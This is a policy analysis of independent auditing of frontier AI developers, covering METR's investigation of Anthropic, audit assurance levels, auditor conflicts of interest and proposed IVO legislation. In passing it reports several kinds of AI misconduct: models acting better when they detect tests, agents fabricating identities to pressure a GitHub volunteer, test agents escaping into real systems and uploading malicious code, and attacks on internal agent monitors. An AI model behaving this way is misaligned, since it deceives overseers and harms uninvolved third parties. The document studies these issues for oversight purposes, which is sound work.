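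In 2026, according to *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its own risks. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

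Other nonprofits and research groups focus on specific risks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal of its own while appearing to cooperate. SecureBio examines whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers bring in both groups before a release. The results appear in the evaluators' own papers or in a few paragraphs of the developer's system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model.

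Commercial security firms attack the model or the software around it. Irregular, for example, measures how well a model can hack, and Gray Swan tries to bypass models' safeguards. The developer is the client, and outsiders generally learn only what it chooses to put in the system card.

Accounting and certification firms mostly examine procedures. In January 2025 the certification firm Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has a documented way of assigning responsibility and handling risk, but not of how any particular Claude model behaves. Accountants also issue data security reports, called SOC 2 reports, which customers usually read under a confidentiality agreement. The consulting firm Accenture is more directly involved with the models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic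 listed Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts openly downloadable models.

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to work out what a proper audit would involve and to get companies and governments to demand one. AVERI does not sell audits.

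### What a full audit would require

AVERI's main statement of that standard is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require deep and secure access to information that is not public. Under this definition, most current outside assessments are not audits, because the assessors work from public documents and from products that anyone can use.

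The first part resembles the Illinois audit. In the second part, an auditor would also compare the company's promises with industry best practice and could report that one round of biological-weapons testing was not enough.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the risks of deliberate misuse (such as cyberattacks), unintended behaviour by the system, theft of the model or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want the auditor to examine the whole company. Even if a model passes every test of its safeguards, an intruder can copy its files and remove the safeguards, and a model that never goes on sale can still do damage inside the developer's own network.

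The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much an auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They recommend this level as a minimum for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and an assessment of risk across the whole company. The auditor assumes still less at the two higher levels, and at AAL-4 could rule out any significant deception by the company.

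Auditors get more access at higher levels. Depending on the scope, they can examine the model's inner workings, the training process, governance records and records of how the company divides its computing power, and they can interview staff. For the most sensitive material, part of the audit team might read documents on the developer's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system might also summarise records that the company will not show to any outsider.

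Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and propose research and pilot projects to change that. Deception is the hard part because an auditor who reads what the company hands over can find errors in it, but cannot tell what the company kept back. To rule out a secret training run, for instance, someone would have to account for the developer's chips. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, yet METR warned that its own practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

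Staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which might do such audits, helped write the paper. But Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks the talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to game the benchmark.

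Cotra's objection is strong for claims that a model is safe. An accountant can check a company's cash balance against a bank statement, but no such document exists for the claim that a model will not sabotage its developer's work. The objection is much weaker for factual questions about the company, such as whether it ran the tests it promised or which employees can copy the model. Auditors could answer those questions now, and the Illinois statute mostly requires answers of that kind.

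### METR at Anthropic, August to November 2026

METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best available example of deep access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This mattered because the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

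Anthropic's own public risk report had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed (Benzinga, 2026). The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

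In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it used a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

The new investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, including some fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes metrics on several stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

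Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked to use the unreleased models itself nor was allowed to, according to Brinsa. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety. Without those figures, a developer's promises to put safety first are hard to test.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November 2026. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous.

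The public part of the case depends largely on one index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. After October 2025, that index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

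METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means that if the pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR was right to give those polls little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

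### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

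Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that might show other laboratories how to speed up their research. That is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be very valuable to a competitor. But only METR can tell whether the redactions were made for that reason or to avoid embarrassment, and it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

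The terms vary between METR's reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter METR review published in October, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redactions mattered to its conclusions apart from those it noted. A customer who hears that METR "reviewed" a developer has to look up which terms applied.

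The most useful result came from comparing the two versions of the August report. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main measures. Brinsa reports that METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as about two rather than below two. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the discrepancy from the public text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

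On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended share-offering filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR had no power to make Anthropic change its assessment. It may have had some influence, but Cotra notes that Anthropic had already said in an earlier filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

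METR's donors in effect paid for this check. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts no money from AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

In October, while that work was under way, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the power to require redactions. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

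The case for this arrangement is that tests run before release, through the same interface customers use, miss risks from how a developer uses its models internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It suggests starting with how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

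Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges doubts METR's independence and argues that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Embedded evaluators have less authority than the bank supervisors to whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared them, because a bank cannot remove the supervisors whom regulators place inside it. An evaluator without formal power can still publish a disagreement, as METR did in November, and can tell the public if the company expels it. That can restrain a company that cares about its reputation, but it would not stop one that had decided to go ahead anyway.

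### What auditors miss even with good access

Developers keep changing the model, the software around it and its settings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The annual Illinois audit could therefore describe a model that customers no longer use. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state its assumptions and expire automatically when any of them stops being true. Fixes also need to be checked. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities in its monitoring that affected working systems, but that METR has not verified the patches.

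Tests can also understate what a model can do. A tester with three weeks and simple tools may fail to get a result that a determined user gets in three months, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. A test becomes saturated when models solve nearly every task in it, and two models of very different ability can then get the same score. This had begun to happen to Anthropic's tests by August.

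A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In a 2025 study of scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that someone might be evaluating them. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they did not. A clean result on such a test could therefore mean either that the model is well behaved or that it recognised the test.

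The study was possible because the models wrote down their reasoning. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

### Tests that harm outsiders

To find out whether a model can break into a network, a tester gives it hacking tools and a target, and often turns off its safeguards. If the test environment has a route to the internet, the model may attack somebody who never agreed to take part.

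*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) recounts one of several such incidents in 2026, in which agents invented human identities during a UK AISI cyber test and used them to manipulate people. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos 5 used the fake identities to press a real volunteer on the software site GitHub to approve malicious code. UK AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

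Anthropic separately disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its September 2026 account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Models can therefore mistake real systems for a test, as well as recognise tests.

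By the end of September, METR's president, Chris Painter, had testified to the US Senate about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face and about patterns across the industry (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). By then, METR had also done an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

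Attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models in March, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. But an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, which gives those developers a legitimate reason to have auditors work on the developers' premises and equipment.

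More audits would mean a greater number of dangerous tests, so a law that encourages audits has to deal with that danger. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, meaning legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice, provided that this does not leave a gap in liability. That condition matters most to bystanders. If a model damaged another company's network during a test, and the law fully protected both the auditor and the developer, that company would have nobody to sue.

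### How many organisations could do a deep audit?

No official register of capable auditors exists, so any count is rough. Judging by published work, only METR has shown it can use extensive internal data to assess a question across a frontier developer. Perhaps four or five more organisations could audit one subject in depth: Apollo Research on scheming, Redwood Research on monitoring agents, SecureBio on biology, and one or two security firms on hacking. Accenture has the staff to grow quickly but has not yet proved itself in this field. UK AISI and the US centre have the expertise, but private developers cannot hire them to satisfy an audit law.

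In February 2025, METR listed eight companies with published frontier safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Some may fall below the Illinois thresholds, so eight is a reasonable upper estimate of the number of developers that will need an annual audit from 2028. METR spent about 28 person-weeks investigating a single question at Anthropic. If a full audit involved four investigations of that size, it would take about 110 person-weeks, and auditing all eight developers would take about 19 people working full time all year.

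METR's website lists 25 technical staff, apart from its leadership, and most of them have research to do. The Illinois demand is therefore large compared with METR, though tiny compared with any big accounting firm. Continuous assessment would need more people. Embedding six evaluators at each of eight developers would take 48 people, almost twice METR's technical staff, not counting those needed to test new models under the European code of practice.

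Few people outside the developers understand frontier training well enough to question those who do it. This shortage is a more pressing constraint on METR than money, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors with different specialities form consortia, and that the field set up an accreditation scheme with several tiers.

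Illinois does not have to wait for either, because an accounting firm that hired a few safety specialists could probably do the narrower audit the state's statute requires by 2028. There may therefore be enough auditors to meet the legal requirement on time, but their audits would fall well short of AAL-2.

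## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the developer be independent?

The Illinois statute forbids a developer from tying an auditor's pay to the findings, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to please the developer.

Letting the developer choose and pay its auditor can distort the reports even if nobody takes a bribe. Suppose two firms agree on every clear case but differ on doubtful ones, such as whether a safety test that the developer ran a week late counts as a material deviation. The developer will tend to keep the firm that resolves doubts in its favour. After a few years the lenient firm has more clients and the strict firm fewer, though neither has written anything it believed to be false. Competition makes this worse because the customer is the company being audited, while the deployers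 and members of the public who rely on the report have no say in who writes it. An auditor that expects to give a favourable report anyway can also underbid its rivals by skipping some of the work.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how strong this effect can be comes from factories in Gujarat, India. From 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

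The existing system worked badly. Auditors and plant representatives said in interviews that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300 at the time). Plants that stayed under the old rules reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed most of them only as a formality.

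The old rules already contained safeguards that now appear in proposals for AI. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued as before. For the other half, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

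Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new rules, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations.

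Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that it reported more truthfully under the new rules. That makes it unlikely that the old problem was caused by a few dishonest firms, or that better firms had chosen the new system.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

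### Credit ratings before 2008

Companies and banks that issue bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate the risk of default. Before the financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating, triple-A, to thousands of securities built from American mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

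The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, so their bad forecasts alone don't prove bias. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the fee arrangement mattered too. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at one agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are securities that repackage other loans and bonds. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades, so the agency had better information than the ratings it sold reflected. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

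### How far the two cases carry over

The Gujarat study provides the stronger evidence because the researchers assigned plants at random, but Gujarat's audit market looks less like the one for frontier AI. It had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, so the researchers could assign auditors at random with little loss of expertise. Anyone with the right equipment could also measure the same chimney again to check an auditor's reading. In frontier AI, perhaps eight developers will need the Illinois audit, about half a dozen organisations can examine even one subject in depth, and no instrument measures whether a safety framework is adequate.

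The credit ratings market is a closer comparison to frontier AI auditing. A few agencies competed for the business of a limited number of investment banks, so offending one bank could be expensive. The agencies also gave opinions about rare events, which could take years to prove wrong. The same is true of a judgement that a model poses little catastrophic risk. If commercial auditors of frontier AI become biased, the bias is therefore more likely to appear in their judgements than in invented numbers.

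Publicity may help AI auditors resist pressure from the developers who pay them. Only a few audits will be published each year, and rivals, journalists and researchers will probably read all of them, whereas in Gujarat even the regulator hardly looked at the audits. But readers can only catch problems in the parts the developer has not redacted.

### When an evaluator needs access more than fees

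METR accepts no money from AI companies, so no developer can pressure it by withholding payment. But it still needs access, and developers decide which evaluators to admit, what those evaluators see and whether to invite them back. Even a charity therefore has a reason to avoid displeasing the developers it evaluates.

An evaluator also needs the developer's staff to talk freely. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say what information was involved.

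The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. The letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, said that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

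Outsiders do not know enough to decide between these accounts. A developer must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it would probably admit fewer evaluators if it could not. But employees who have seen colleagues dismissed, in at least one case apparently over contact with METR, will probably say less the next time an evaluator interviews them unless they know what the offence was. The evaluator may never notice what they leave out. California's whistleblower law protects certain reports to the attorney general or a federal authority, but it may not cover a conversation with a private evaluator.

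OpenAI has also had a large part in setting the terms of outside assessment. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that in September the company published four areas it wanted assessors to cover and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. In November it named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

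A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI under restricted access, looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. Apollo can't force OpenAI to show it anything. But according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let the group publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is useful because Apollo can then tell readers what it was unable to check.

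### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

Some proposals try to address this conflict of interest by licensing the verifier. The idea goes back to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, who worked on it partly with Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. In Hadfield's "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government supervises the regulators, not the developers, and withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails to maintain standards.

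In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a voluntary version called "private governance" and compared it to bank supervision. A developer that submitted to an approved private body would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of the model.

Fathom, a nonprofit, turned the idea of private governance into model legislation and calls the private bodies involved independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government sets safety standards based on outcomes, licensed IVOs compete to verify whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to gain a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers.

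The conflict of interest is harder to manage when oversight is voluntary. In Hadfield's market, a developer that finds every licensed regulator too strict still has to choose one. Under an opt-in system it can leave, so verifiers have to compete with the option of no verification. The legal reward for joining must then be large enough to keep developers in, and a large reward comes at the expense of people who would otherwise have won damages.

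### The federal bill and the state measures

Legislators have taken up the IVO model in Congress and at least three states. Virginia has only directed a state commission to study it, so the state has not yet decided who would select, pay or license verifiers, what they would disclose or what protection verification would bring. Connecticut and California went further, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

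| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Connecticut pilot | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Federal bill introduced in July, not law | Enacted in spring 2026 as a multiyear pilot | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Who selects | The developer | The company seeking certification | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer | The company seeking certification | The developer |
| Who licenses | A new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department | The state consumer-protection department, for up to five IVOs | The state attorney general |
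| What is disclosed | A summary and redacted report at least every six months | The certification; further disclosure is unclear | In an early version, yearly reports with aggregated results |
| Legal protection | Almost complete immunity for the IVO, none for the developer | Certification helps a company in court without fully shielding it | A shield from tort liability for developers that met the standards |

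The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has six sponsors from both parties, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including outside audits, and that the company had never before backed a federal mandate of this kind.

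The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two separate outside checks. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. The audit terms repeat much of the Illinois statute, and no one would license the auditor. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed IVO.

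The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, which the Illinois auditor need not do. The test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The IVO would also cover models that the developer uses only internally. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not soften a draft before the government saw it.

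The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. The bill itself does not require the developer to adopt the recommended fixes, though the Under Secretary's regulations could specify when it must. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, who could suspend the model.

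The bill improves on Illinois's approach to secrecy. The developer would still redact the public version of the report, but the Under Secretary could read the full report and decide whether a redaction was too broad. A developer that refused an IVO access to its records, systems or staff could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the bill has no clause protecting employees from dismissal for what they tell an IVO, so it would not settle a dispute like the one at OpenAI.

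If the bill passed, developers would probably lose most of their state duties on catastrophic risk as well. The bill would bar states from imposing their own transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers in this area. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the bill's targets. General laws, including ordinary negligence law, would still apply.

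The bill's ban on linking pay to results applies to the yearly compliance audit. The section on IVOs has no such ban and leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. Those rules could include the same ban, but a developer would still choose its verifier from the licensed list and could presumably switch to another when the engagement ended.

### Can a licence replace a different client?

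The AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, accepts the reasons for using private verifiers, such as their closeness to the technology and their ability to keep standards current. But it objects that developers would typically select and pay the independent verification organisations (IVOs), which gives the IVOs a financial incentive that may conflict with strict standards. Instead of relying on IVOs, it would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers could lose their own money if they misjudged the risk.

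Under the FRONTIER Act, the objection applies to the standards auditors use as well as to their individual findings. An IVO applying for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. A developer could compare the approved plans and hire the IVO with the easiest tests. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants could look for a lenient auditor, but the legal limit on each pollutant was the same whoever measured it.

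IVO supporters can answer that a lenient verifier could lose its licence. Fathom stresses that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate entities. The FRONTIER Act adds a stronger incentive for IVOs to report weaknesses. It requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable risk, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the IVO market and its independence from the industry.

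These are real improvements, but the Gujarat case shows the risk of relying on the licence. Auditors there were also licensed, and the regulator could revoke their licences for false reports. The threat had little effect because nobody routinely checked the auditors' readings. A licence deters leniency only if somebody is likely to detect the leniency and is willing to act on it.

Some rough figures show how likely detection has to be. Suppose keeping a client is worth $5 million in future profit to an IVO, and a lenient report raises the chance of keeping it by 40 percentage points. Leniency is then worth $2 million. If the government finds out, the IVO loses its licence and all its clients. An IVO with one client stands to lose $5 million, so leniency pays unless the chance of detection is above 40%. An IVO with four similar clients stands to lose $20 million, and a chance above 10% is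 enough to deter it. In general, for an IVO with n equally valuable clients and a gain of r in the chance of renewal, the chance of detection d must satisfy:

d > r / n

So the threat works best on an IVO with many clients. But there are only about eight developers, so such an IVO would have a large share of the market, and the government might not dare to close it. Accounting has had this problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and left four very large firms. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of putting the firm on trial, and many observers thought they did so partly because they feared leaving only three large firms.

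### Which remedies would work with eight clients?

Having a public body assign the auditor addresses the conflict most directly, because a developer cannot reward leniency if it does not choose its auditor. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. The US Senate voted for such a reform in 2010, under which a board would have assigned agencies to rate complicated securities. But the final Dodd-Frank Act made the board depend on a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set it up.

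A lottery would suit frontier AI poorly because it might assign biologists to examine how a company monitors its AI agents. A public body could instead choose from a short list of qualified specialists for each subject. That would shift leverage from the developer to the government, which might choose a lenient auditor for a company it favoured or a harsh one for a company it disliked. Critics already fear political interference with the federal testing centre. Giving the people who assign auditors fixed terms and publishing the reasons for each choice would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

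Pooled fees would suit a system in which a public body assigns auditors. Each developer would pay into a fund according to its size, and the fund would pay the assigned auditor. Without assignment, developers could still drop a strict auditor. The FRONTIER Act already has large developers pay fees to cover the cost of their federal registration, so Congress could extend that mechanism. The Gujarat pool paid nearly twice the going rate because the going rate did not cover the work. A fund that paid AI auditors too little would give them the same reason to skip tests.

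Rotating auditors looks like a weaker remedy. Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep reports honest, probably because an auditor who had to leave one plant still wanted a reputation for leniency to attract others. American legislators considered compulsory rotation for company auditors in 2002 but did not adopt it, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour. In frontier AI, rotation would also waste scarce knowledge. METR needed eleven weeks to investigate one question at Anthropic, and a replacement would have to learn much of the same background. Rotating the lead investigator within the same organisation would preserve more of that knowledge, but the organisation would still want to keep the client.

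Re-checks are more promising, and the FRONTIER Act partly provides for them by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the bill doesn't require these orders to be random or regular, or require a different IVO to do the work, and a verifier checking itself would be of little use. Congress could fix this by requiring a second organisation to repeat a random part of every assessment. If each audit consisted of four investigations of the size METR carried out, repeating one of the four at all eight developers would take about five more full-time people.

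Re-checks would catch some faults much better than others. A second team can establish whether a developer ran a test, rerun a benchmark or count the employees who can copy a model. It can't measure whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest teams might disagree about that. Auditors should therefore report facts separately from judgements, so that a regulator can penalise factual errors without punishing every difference of opinion. Gujarat's accuracy bonus would work for the facts too, and a government could carry out a threat to cut pay modestly even against an IVO it can't do without.

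The last possible remedy is to make careless auditors pay for the harm they fail to prevent. The FRONTIER Act would instead make a licensed IVO immune from claims for losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through wilful misconduct, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. A company that lost $1 billion of property could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had lied, although it could still sue the developer. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the fines in that section apply only to developers.

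Some protection is justified. The bill sets the same threshold for catastrophic harm as California's SB 53, and a single claim of that size would bankrupt any specialist auditor. Without a limit on liability, few organisations would apply for a licence. That could delay the requirement to hire an IVO, which begins only a year after the government has licensed one able to take the work. But Congress could protect IVOs from bankruptcy and still hold them liable for carelessness, for example by capping their liability at several years of fees and removing the cap for deliberate deception, so that an IVO would risk some of its own money on every report.

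## Can business customers check the models they buy?

Until outside audits become common, a company that builds on a frontier model has to rely largely on what it can find out for itself. It can learn a lot about how the model behaves in the company's own work, including whether the answers are right, how the service handles data and how often it fails, but very little about how the developer trained the model, what the model could do without its safeguards, or how well the developer protects the weights (the files that contain everything the model has learned). Government tests don't fill the gap. Raconteur, a British business publication, points out that UK AISI does not assess what a model will do in a particular organisation or industry.

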